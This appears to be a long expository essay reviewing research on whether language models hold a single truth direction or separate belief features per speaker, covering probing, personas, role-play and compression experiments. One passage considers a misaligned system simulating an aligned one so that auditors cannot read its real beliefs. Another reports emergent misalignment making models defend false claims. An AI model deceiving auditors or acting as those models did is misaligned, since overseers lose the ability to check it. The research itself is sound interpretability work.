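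Memorisation presumably came first because the network can't compare a stated attribute with a stored one until it has stored something. The truth direction may have taken much longer to appear because it lowered the average loss only slightly, as only about 10,000 of the first million texts were false. A higher ρ delayed the direction further, although it still appeared at ρ = 0.999.

In these one-layer networks, the direction was clear at x′, where the network needs it to predict y′. At y, probes usually did only slightly better than chance. Researchers who probe only the last token of a statement could miss a signal like this. In three-layer networks, one layer usually compared x and y at the position of y instead, and the next layer copied the result to x′.

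Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order of events when they trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false. By the end of training, a probe could separate true from false almost perfectly. But they trained each network on only one kind of fact and left transfer between kinds of facts to future work, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network shares one truth direction across domains. In all of this training data, two neighbouring statements had the same truth value by design, so the results don't show how strongly truth values have to co-occur.

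The evidence from large models is less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues tested published copies of EleutherAI's language model Pythia-6.9B from many stages of training. They gave these copies a factual statement to complete, after a context of other statements that were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the statement correctly and how much more uncertain it was after a false context than after a true one. They also trained a probe to tell true contexts from false ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

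| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Pythia's sensitivity to false context continued to grow after most of the memorisation was over, but the two phases were no longer distinct. The probe was already improving while the model was still memorising, perhaps because ordinary training text keeps introducing new facts. More importantly, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia. The signal emerged gradually over many layers, so the large model probably relies at least partly on another mechanism. They present their network only as one way a truth direction can arise.

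Tests on Meta's Llama-3-8B fit the prediction about behaviour better. The correct answer was about 4.6 times more probable after two true sentences than after two false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also steered one layer's activations away from the average for false sentences and towards the average for true ones, which tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

However, all the sentences in the Llama test were about which language someone speaks. After seeing two wrong languages, a model could infer that the prompt is a list of wrong languages, without having any general representation of truth. The steering results also can't show whether a direction found with these sentences would work for arithmetic or medicine.

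### Whether false statements cluster in real text

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for direct evidence of truth co-occurrence in MAVEN-FACT, a dataset of labelled events from 4,480 documents. From the 2,913 documents in its training set, they kept the 71,274 event mentions whose labels express certainty. Of these, 2.09% were "certain-false". If mentions were independent, the chance that two from the same document are both certain-false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. They conclude that false assertions cluster, and that a network can therefore reduce its loss by keeping track of truth.

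*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative label for an event that, according to the text, certainly didn't happen, not for a false assertion. In one example, a driver applied the brakes but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the negative label because the driver didn't stop, although the sentence may be true. Annotators also had to judge each event from the text alone, so they couldn't identify false claims.

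The documents probably contain few false claims anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles on major events, though Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Nearly a third of the articles in the full collection are about military conflicts, and others are about hurricanes or concert tours.

The figures therefore show that events that didn't happen tend to appear in the same article. This is unsurprising, since an article about a cancelled tour, for instance, will mention several concerts that never took place. The annotation rules may have added to the effect. When an event certainly didn't happen, Li and colleagues told annotators to give the same label to every event marked as a precondition for it. This rule links labels within an article even if the text doesn't.

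Even if the label did identify false assertions, the effect would be small. Finding one false statement in an article would raise the chance that another is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%. On average, checking one statement would reduce uncertainty about the truth of another by roughly 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.08 bits in the artificial data at ρ = 0.99. A network could reduce it further by combining evidence from many statements, but truth is much easier to exploit in the artificial data, where one statement reveals T almost perfectly.

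Truth co-occurrence is still plausible. Some writers are more careful than others, and people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe several. The Llama result also indirectly supports it, because ordinary training would be unlikely to make a model less confident after false sentences if falsehoods never clustered. A proper test would need documents with individually fact-checked claims. Each claim should also be labeled by domain, because clustering within one domain supports a different conclusion from clustering across domains.

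### Reliability in two domains

In the artificial data, a single T governs the whole text, but real writers can be reliable about one subject and unreliable about another. Extending the calculation to two domains shows how much this matters. The numbers below are only illustrative and don't come from Ravfogel and colleagues.

Suppose a text contains a statement about geography and then one about medicine. Each is true with probability ½, and their truth values agree with probability q. Without information about the geography statement, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the medical statement is true. Given the geography statement's truth value, the medical statement has the same value with probability q, which leaves H₂(q) bits of uncertainty. A network that determines whether the geography statement is true can therefore reduce the uncertainty about the medical statement by 1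 − H₂(q) bits.

| Probability of agreement, q | Remaining uncertainty, H₂(q) | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The saving falls quickly as the domains agree less often. When they agree nine times out of ten (q = 0.9), almost half of it is gone, and at q = 0.6 a network that treats the domains separately loses only 0.03 bits. These figures also assume that statements are equally likely to be true or false, which favors a shared feature. If 99% of statements in each domain were true, perfect agreement would save at most 0.08 bits. So truth co-occurrence supports a shared feature only as far as reliability in one domain predicts reliability in another, for instance because much of the text comes from groups of speakers who are truthful about everything.

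If q is low, truth co-occurrence can still favour separate features. The truth of one medical statement may strongly predict the truth of another, which would reward a feature for reliability in medicine. Even if q is high, the network may not use a single feature, because it could keep one for each domain and learn a connection between them. A shared feature may be a simpler way to get the same reduction in loss, but the entropy calculation doesn't measure simplicity.

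The artificial data barely distinguish the truth of a statement from the reliability of the text it appears in, because T determines both. In real text the two can differ, since an encyclopedia can contain an error and a conspiracy theorist can get a date right. A network predicts better if it can estimate how reliable the rest of the text will be, and the truth of each statement is evidence for that estimate. The network might therefore share one truth feature across all domains but estimate reliability separately for medicine and geography. It might also have a separate truth feature for each domain and a single estimate of reliability.

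The one-layer network suggests a reason, independent of q, for sharing the truth feature. The entries left over from "France Rome" differ from those left over from a false medical statement, but both make the activation longer. If a network stored facts from both domains in this way, normalisation would put all the mismatches on the same side of one direction. The argument for the single-feature view would be stronger if large models worked this way, but the Pythia results give no sign that normalisation plays this role.

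### When there is no stored answer

The network treats an attribute as correct if it usually follows the subject in the training data, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. If most training texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would store Sydney, and the true statement "Australia Canberra" would produce a mismatch. The truth direction would then represent a truth-like feature, agreement with what the training text usually says, rather than truth itself. False attributes are also random in the artificial data, whereas real falsehoods sometimes form consistent systems that a network could learn to predict.

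The comparison also requires the network to have stored the right answer. Suppose it has stored nothing about a subject, so the subject contributes nothing to the sum. In the earlier example with all strengths equal to 1, only the two entries from the attribute remain. The squared length of the activation at y is then 2 + 2 × (½)² = 2.5, and the position entry after normalisation is 1/√2.5, or about 0.63. This value is the same for every attribute, so it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

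A larger network could compute an answer instead of recalling it, as it would for a new sum. The same kind of comparison could then work, but the truth direction would be only as accurate as the computed answer. A network presumably can neither recall nor compute whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A truth signal that only detects matches would therefore give "even" and "odd" the same value, and in the one-layer example both would fall just on the false side of the threshold.

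## Simulated speakers and the argument for one belief feature per speaker

In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, all the true texts agree, so a network can store one correct answer for each subject. But writers on the internet disagree, so to predict a writer's next word, a language model needs information about what that writer believes, whether or not the belief is correct. This is the main reason to expect separate belief features for different speakers, and it also raises the possibility that a network has no view of its own.

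### Predicting what a writer will say

When a text could have come from several kinds of writer, the best prediction is a weighted average over them:

P(word | text) = Σₖ P(k | text) · P(word | k, text)

Here P(k | text) is the probability, given the text so far, that writer k wrote it, and P(word | k, text) is the probability that writer k would write that word next.

Suppose a geologist would complete the sentence "The Earth is about" with an age of 4.5 billion years 98% of the time, and a young-earth creationist would do so 3% of the time. If the earlier text makes it 90% likely that the author is the geologist, this age gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.885. If the creationist is 90% likely instead, the probability is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.125.

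Neither calculation uses the Earth's actual age. A network could make these predictions with only two features, one for what geologists believe and one for what creationists believe. It might also represent a belief of its own, but if it stored that belief in the same way as everyone else's, an auditor would struggle to tell which one it was.

But storing every speaker's beliefs separately is wasteful, because people agree about most things. With 1,000 speakers and 10,000 statements, a network would have to store ten million opinions. If the speakers fell into two groups whose members always agreed with each other, it could instead store 20,000 opinions and 1,000 group memberships. Training should therefore favour features that many speakers share, and if one group is usually right, its shared feature will closely match whether statements are true.

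### When truthful speakers form a group

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a hypothesis and tests it. The paper starts from Jacob Andreas's 2022 suggestion that a language model infers who produced a text and continues it according to that agent's goals and beliefs. It adds that a model can cluster agents into personas, groups with common features. For example, Wikipedia and scientific writing share a formal tone and many citations. If a model puts both in a truthful persona, it can infer that Wikipedia will be right about a topic even if only scientific writing covered that topic in training.

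Their main test uses invented arithmetic. Each training text names an agent and gives an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has a true reading and a false one. If the true reading of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful agent writes 5 and an untruthful agent writes 1. Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on two kinds of corpus, each with four agents and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. With eight operators, the agents are truthful about the following ones, apart from occasional exceptions:

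| Agent | Grouped corpus | Scattered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A | all eight | 1 and 2 |
| B | all eight | 3 and 4 |
| C | none | 5 and 6 |
| D | none | 7 and 8 |

They then trained linear probes on the activation at the equals sign, before the network gives its answer, to predict whether that answer will be true. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. For every number of operators, the probes did better on the grouped corpus. On the scattered corpus, their scores varied widely with the choice of training operators. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because half of the agents' answers are true in the grouped corpus and only a quarter in the scattered one, and this proportion affects the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) used to evaluate the probes.

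The difference between the corpora explains most of the result. In the grouped corpus, a probe only has to detect whether the agent is A or B, which also works for operators outside its training data. In the scattered corpus, no agent is generally truthful. Suppose a probe adds one score for the agent and one for the operator. A is right about operator 1 and wrong about operator 3, and B is the opposite. The two right pairs then have the same combined score as the two wrong pairs, so the probe can't separate them, as with the swapped capitals of France and Italy. The network can learn each combination separately, but then there is little reason to expect a probe trained on some operators to work on others.

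In the grouped corpus, A and B's reading counts as true only because Joshi and colleagues called it true. If they had swapped the names, C and D would be the truthful agents, and the network would have learned the same thing. The general feature therefore represents whether an agent belongs to a group that agrees, and it tracks truth only if the group is right.

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested whether a network extends an agent's habits to an operator the agent never used in the training data. Agents A and B used the true reading of all four operators, and C used the false reading. Agents D to G ranged from untruthful to truthful on three operators and never appeared with the fourth. On the fourth operator, the network gave true answers for G and false ones for D. When the data had no group of truthful agents, the probability of the true answer was near 0 in some runs and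 near 1 in others.

They also checked whether the network computes only the answer it is about to give. On the held-out operator, they trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false answer. As a control, they trained probes to read the answer to an unrelated operation.

| Agent | True answer | Control | False answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (least truthful) | 93% | 48% | 96% | 25% |
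| E | 92% | 45% | 95% | 25% |
| F | 98% | 45% | 91% | 25% |
| G (most truthful) | 100% | 46% | 79% | 24% |

The network seems to compute both answers for every agent and then select one. It therefore has something like two belief features, one per group rather than one per speaker. This would be harder for a network trained on ordinary text, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Such a network has to infer the speaker instead of reading a label, and truthful speakers don't agree on everything.

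### Truthful fine-tuning in a language model

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further) on 80% of the questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about climate.

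| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on true answers nearly doubled the share of truthful responses on TruthfulQA, and fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia or search questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. The gain was about as large when Joshi and colleagues left a category of questions, such as those about specialised fields, out of the fine-tuning and tested the model on that category. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions produced the full effect, which suggests that it selected a pattern the model already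 had.

But the pattern may be one of style. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could improve by learning to contradict the question or to write more cautiously, without any feature for truth. The last column of the table makes this explanation more likely. On misconceptions from a different dataset, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. The damage from fine-tuning on false answers clearly carried over to that dataset. Joshi and colleagues say that, without knowing which features define the persona, they can't conclude that models robustly learn truthfulness.

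Their other result comes from a probe that receives only the question. It used Alpaca's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the coming answer would be truthful, and reached an F1 score of about 65%. It did no better than chance on the instructions that precede the question. Since there is no answer yet, this probe can't be detecting whether a statement is true. It estimates how reliable the answer will be, which may depend on the kind of speaker the question suggests, or just on how misleading the question is.

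The probe's success also varied by topic, from 80% on history to 55% on stereotypes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that truthful agents may form much smaller clusters instead of one persona for all topics. If so, the grouping argument implies separate features, one for each area in which the same speakers are reliable.

### How many speakers a network could represent

Burns's list of truth-like features would stay short if speakers fell into a few groups. The Google DeepMind researchers who put Alice's opinions into prompts don't expect so few groups in very capable models. They expect such a model to simulate many other agents and to represent those agents' knowledge much as it represents its own, with the same logical consistency. The simulated agents needn't be human. For instance, a misaligned superintelligent system would probably have a very good model of an aligned one.

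Their most troubling example is an agent that shares all of the model's beliefs except one. A model might simulate such an agent to work out what would follow if it were wrong about some claim, which requires assuming the claim is false while keeping its other beliefs roughly the same. An auditor who checked a feature on a thousand other questions could not tell whether it represented the model's beliefs or the agent's, even though the two could differ on the question the auditor cares about.

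These researchers also argue that networks have plenty of room to store the beliefs of so many agents. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers to predict sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. Each agent has a hidden state that changes over time, and an ideal observer would keep a probability distribution over each agent's possible states. Linear probes recovered both distributions almost perfectly from the network's last layer (R² of at least 0.992). The two distributions also occupied separate parts of the activation, so Ehrlich and colleagues could replace one agent's distribution and change the network's predictions accordingly.

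Representing independent agents separately takes much less space than representing them jointly. If each of N independent agents has k possible states, a joint distribution over all their combinations needs kᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate distributions need N(k − 1). For ten agents with three states each, that is 59,048 numbers compared with 20. A network could therefore need little extra space to represent another speaker.

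These "beliefs", though, are the observer's estimates of an agent's state, not the agent's opinions about the world. The mathematical result also requires the agents' states to be uncorrelated at the start. Real speakers' opinions are highly correlated, partly because they live in the same world. Most people believe that Paris is in France because it is, so a network could store the fact once and record who disagrees. A network could likewise represent the agent that differs from the model on one claim as the model's beliefs plus a single correction. Simulating many speakers therefore doesn't imply having a complete belief feature for each one.

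The DeepMind researchers accepted that they had no solid evidence for their view. They searched for the beliefs of other entities, using statements that pair a political stance with a mistaken belief, and found only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They attributed this as much to weak models or a flawed experiment as to a fault in the hypothesis, and most of them remained 90–95% confident in it. They also thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from that of simulated agents, and said a demonstration of this would change their minds.

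### Reading the right answer while the model gives a wrong one

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested how a network represents the truth while it speaks for someone who is wrong. They fine-tuned eight open models on twelve tasks, so that each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 31 + 25 is 66.

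Mallen and Belrose considered several ways a model might represent this. It might represent only the current speaker's view, in which case a probe trained on Alice's prompts would either track Bob's errors when his name appears or stop working. It might represent both speakers' views in every prompt. Or it might always represent the truth and change its output to match Bob's view only at the end. In the last two cases, the probe could still track the truth in Bob's prompts.

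They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes in the last column use the difference between the average activations of true and false items.

| Task | Model's answer as Alice | Model's answer as Bob | Probe in Bob's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
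| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Average of eleven tasks | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

On average, the probes recovered more of the truth than Bob's answers contain, but less than the models can express as Alice. This counts against the idea that a model represents only the current speaker's view. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice, which suggests that Bob's view can still be read from the model. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic networks, where true and false answers were available at the same time.

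These models are an imperfect test of how networks represent real speakers. The fine-tuning made only small changes to models that could already do many of the tasks, so Bob may be just a small modification of an existing truth feature. His wrong sums also depend on the correct ones, because a model has to find 56 before it can change the first digit, whereas a creationist doesn't work out the Earth's real age first. In one task, Bob's answer doesn't depend on the correct answer. He judges whether one sentence follows from another only by whether the second contains a negation word, and a different type of linear probe still recovered the truth with a score of 0.91.

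Middle layers gave the clearest signal of the truth regardless of the speaker, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned and probed each task separately, so their results don't show whether the representation of truth that persists in Bob's prompts is the same feature across tasks.

### Characters in a story

A model often tracks the beliefs of people described in a text rather than those of its writer. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In a well-known one, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models in the Olmo 2 family do better on false-belief tasks.

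*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes could separately decode what the main character believes and what an all-knowing reader would believe. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes weren't trained on, so the models probably use this information.

This is good evidence that a network can represent two conflicting beliefs about the same thing, but not that it has a separate belief feature for each person. The network could have a single slot for "what the character believes" and fill it with Maxi's belief in one story and someone else's in the next. The number of belief features would then depend on how many perspectives a text requires at once, which is much smaller than the number of people in the training data. The all-knowing reader's view also covers only what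 is true in the story, which may differ from what the model represents as true of the real world.

### Role-play and the assistant's character

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through post-training, which rewards the answers of a helpful assistant. This could change the argument about speakers, because one character now matters more than the others. If the model consistently simulates that character, a feature that seems to represent truth could instead represent the assistant's beliefs.

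However, post-training doesn't give a model the same character in every context. *I am large, I contain multitudes* reports that models can infer which persona to adopt from earlier yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies. Answers that a model had given after dangerous advice made it more likely to give unsafe advice later. Small clues evidently still affect which speaker a model imitates, as the text-prediction argument would suggest.

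*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether adopting a character also changes what a model represents as true. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.3-70B and personas based on historical figures. For Darwin, they compared claims he would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with claims he would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both kinds of claim are false by modern standards, so a truth feature should be low for both, while a feature for Darwin's beliefs should be high only for the claims he would have accepted.

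A model fine-tuned to speak as a historical figure such as Darwin asserted outdated claims, but the fine-tuning barely raised those claims' scores on a truth probe trained on ordinary facts. When a user challenged the Darwin model about the aether, it largely withdrew the claim while staying in character. A second probe, trained to distinguish what the character would accept from what he would reject, had a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. Under role-play, a general truth direction therefore seems to persist alongside a separate feature for the character's opinions, which is closer to the mixed view than to the view that a network represents only speakers' beliefs. The separation isn't complete, because claims the character would accept consistently scored a little higher on the truth probe than comparable claims he would reject.

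Other kinds of training changed the truth direction's readings much more. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. After this training, the probe's readings for false claims that excuse historical atrocities moved substantially towards true, and the model defended its false claims about half the time when challenged. A training method designed to give a model a lasting character had an intermediate effect, which was clearer in the larger of the two models tested. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary persona training selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview.

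Their results don't settle whose beliefs the truth direction represents. They note that the probe might respond to how likely or coherent a claim sounds instead of whether the model believes it. The probe was trained on plain facts that an ordinary assistant would also endorse, so it can't be used to separate truth from the assistant's beliefs. A direction for the assistant's beliefs would also stay the same while the model plays Darwin and change when training changes the assistant itself.

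## Training on contradictory mathematics and the argument from compression

A network saves space by storing what speakers have in common instead of each speaker's opinions separately. A broader argument for the single-feature view also relies on compression. Training pushes a language model towards a short description of its training text. True statements all describe one world, so a few rules can generate many of them, whereas errors follow no common pattern. The shortest description should therefore store the truth once and treat errors as noise.

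*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests the argument from compression on networks trained on mathematics problems with contradictory answers. The latest version of the preprint withdraws some of the evidence for the argument.

### What an error costs to describe

A network's loss on a token, log₂(1/p), is also the number of bits an efficient code would use for that token, so a lower loss means a shorter description of the text. Minimum description length is the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description. The total includes the bits that describe the model and the bits that describe the data given the model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write it like this for a model that predicts answers:

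total = L(model) + Σ log₂(1/p(answer | question))

Suppose a corpus has 5,000 problems, each with one correct answer and one wrong answer. A compressed description of the corpus has to include the rule for correct answers only once. If each wrong answer is a random choice from twelve possible errors, specifying it takes log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits, so the wrong answers add about 18,000 bits in total. But if all the wrong answers follow one false rule, the description needs only that rule, which may be as short as the correct one. By this argument, compression favours correct answers over random errors, but not over errors that follow an equally short rule.

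Even with scattered errors, a short description doesn't imply that a network will favor the truth. Half the answers in this corpus are wrong, so the best predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, however many bits the errors take to encode. A network would give it a higher probability only if it predicted the corpus less well than the best predictor, perhaps because it learned the rule well and the errors badly.

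### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with worked solutions. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one corpus the errors are random. In another they are coherent, meaning that a single false rule produces every error for a given type of problem. For example, a rule that subtracts one from the second number before multiplying would give 10 × 5 = 40.

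The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. If a network has learned that half the answers are wrong, but not which of twelve errors will appear, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/12, or about 0.04. Compared with any one error, the correct answer gets 92% of the two answers' combined probability, even though the network gives the twelve errors together the same probability as the correct answer.

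To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text now scores exactly 50%, whether it has memorised the particular error or spreads its probability over all twelve. The results below are averages over four training runs, and the last column includes only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length.

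| Parameters | Random errors, against one error | Random errors, summed share | Coherent rule | Coherent rule, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the network prefers correct solutions to random errors by 9 points above chance. A second corpus with a different generator gave almost the same share, 59.4%. The comparison with one error overstates this preference, at 27.6 points. The network shows no preference for correct solutions over the coherent rule at any size.

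Small networks give some probability to strings that never occurred in training, and the sum counts these against the correct answer. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training text, the smallest network scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%. The low shares for the smaller networks therefore don't mean that they prefer errors, and could hide a weak preference for correct answers.

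The preference at 86 million parameters persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for each correct solution, a network that matches frequencies would score 20%, and Krestnikov's scored 36%. By contrast, when 80% of the training texts followed a coherent false rule in a separate experiment, the smallest network favoured the correct answer in fewer than 10% of pairs. Each problem here has only one possible wrong answer, so the pairwise comparison is fair, and the network apparently just follows frequency.

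Splitting probability among many errors can still make a model more accurate, because a model that always writes its most probable answer will write the correct one if the errors are spread thinly enough. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter networks write their own solutions, those trained with random errors factored 70% of expressions correctly, compared with 38% for those trained with the coherent rule. A language model could therefore be right about topics on which people make scattered mistakes, even if it has no special preference for truth.

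### Errors the network can predict

Random errors offer more possible errors per problem than coherent ones, and the network can't predict which one will appear. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov scored larger networks (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) against the same list of about 17 or 18 possible errors for each problem, and changed only how the training text selected an error from the list.

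When the network could learn which error would appear, the share of the correct answer fell from about 55% to between 43% and 45%. Unlike in the comparison with a single error, the number of possible errors can't explain this drop.

Even where the share fell below 50%, the correct answer remained more probable than the selected error. In a hypothetical case, a network could give 44% to the correct answer, 40% to the selected error and 16% to all other answers combined. Krestnikov hasn't established why the share falls below 50%, and the training texts weren't matched in every other respect. The largest of these networks also completed less than half of one pass through their training data.

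### Three withdrawn claims and an exception

The first version of the preprint relied heavily on an experiment with several false rules for each type of problem. Each rule was simple, but the choice among them was random, so a network would need extra bits to describe it. Going from one false rule to two raised the proportion of pairs in which the network favoured the correct answer from 47% to 79%, because the false probability was now split between two answers. The correct answer's share against both false answers combined stayed at 48%, and Krestnikov no longer treats the increase as evidence for compression.

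A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule, which added an offset to a product. The offset came from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If networks discount errors in proportion to their description length, the correct answer should do better against longer tables. Measured against only the one error in the training text, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. But measured against the summed probability of all possible offsets, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. A network that hasn't learned the table spreads its false probability over the possible offsets, which raises the correct answer's share in the comparison with one error.

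In the third withdrawn claim, Krestnikov took the shares slightly below 50% against coherent rules as a sign that the false rules were textually simpler than the correct ones. But the wrong solutions were on average about half a token shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the gap shrinks by about half.

With these claims gone, Krestnikov keeps compression as a motivation for the experiments but not as a mechanism that they measured.

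The table experiment also produced an exception to the result for coherent errors. With a single entry in the table, the false rule adds the same number to the first product in every problem, so it's fully coherent. Yet the correct answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and every run was above 50%. It may matter that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Coherence therefore doesn't always stop models from favoring the correct answer, and the experiments don't establish which properties of a false rule do.

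### A false doctrine as a rival to truth

Apart from this exception, the networks discounted only the errors they couldn't predict. Training on text seems to favour learnable structure, whether or not it is true. A coherent false doctrine has such structure. Young-earth creationism, for instance, derives answers about rocks, fossils and stars from a few premises. If the doctrine is consistent, a feature that tracks what follows from those premises would be truth-like, and compression would do little to remove it.

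This partly supports Burns's hope for a short list of truth-like features. Random errors don't form a system, so they shouldn't produce a feature that competes with truth. But any doctrine that is compact and common enough could be on the list, and an auditor couldn't tell from compactness which entry is true. Competing features also needn't be confined to one domain. A network could have one general feature for science and another for creationism, which is different from having one feature for geology and another for astronomy.

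Real doctrines have to fit with other things people write about, while most of Krestnikov's false rules don't. In one experiment, Krestnikov added a check to each solution, such as substituting the answer back into an equation. A correct answer leaves no remainder, while the false rule leaves a number that is hard to predict. With the check, the smallest network favoured the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 44% for the same tasks without it. The figure fell to about 61% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov measured only pairs, so it's unclear how much of the effect is real or whether it shrinks with size.

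Evidence that conflicts with false calculations doesn't always restore a network's preference for correct answers. In the first version of the preprint, some texts followed a false calculation with a count of the actual objects, such as a prediction of 40 and a count of 50. This didn't work, apparently because the discrepancy followed a rule that the network could learn too.

The evidence that training favors truth over scattered errors comes from one author and from formal mathematics. Krestnikov also altered names in Wikipedia paragraphs. Consistent replacements, such as "Japan" for every "France", again produced no preference for the original. The test with random replacements couldn't detect a preference, because there were thousands of possible names and even a network trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct one less than 6% of the summed probability.

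*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) provides a rough parallel in real text. When the European Union corrects an error in a law, the original publication stays online, and it's as official and well written as the correction. Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and asked which applied. They chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the figure rose to 93%. The models may never have read either version, so this doesn't show that they stored both. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject and relied on an AI model for almost all the readings.

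Other evidence suggests that frequency and later training affect which version a model gives. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but that repeating the less credible claim in the prompt could reverse this preference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce errors from their training text, and that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model that stops repeating a conspiracy theory may still represent what believers in it would say.

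### Stored facts and truth features

Krestnikov measured the probabilities of answers, not the networks' internal representations. A network that assigns 50% probability each to a correct and a false answer could still have a feature that distinguishes them. It could compute both answers, as the arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues did, and use other clues to choose between them. If earlier statements showed which rule a text follows, a feature separating correct from false answers would reduce the loss, as in the artificial texts of Ravfogel and colleagues.

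In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four language models on contradictory biographies and then examined their internal processing. Each of 1,000 invented people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as which university the person attended. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the prediction became steadily more certain until about layer 40, then less certain as the competing answer gained probability. Pham and colleagues found no single circuit that handled all the conflicts, and suggest that distinct circuits may store the competing facts. This fits poorly with the idea that a network stores one version and treats the other as noise. But the compression argument gives no reason to expect the network to favor either version here, because neither is true and neither follows from a compact rule.

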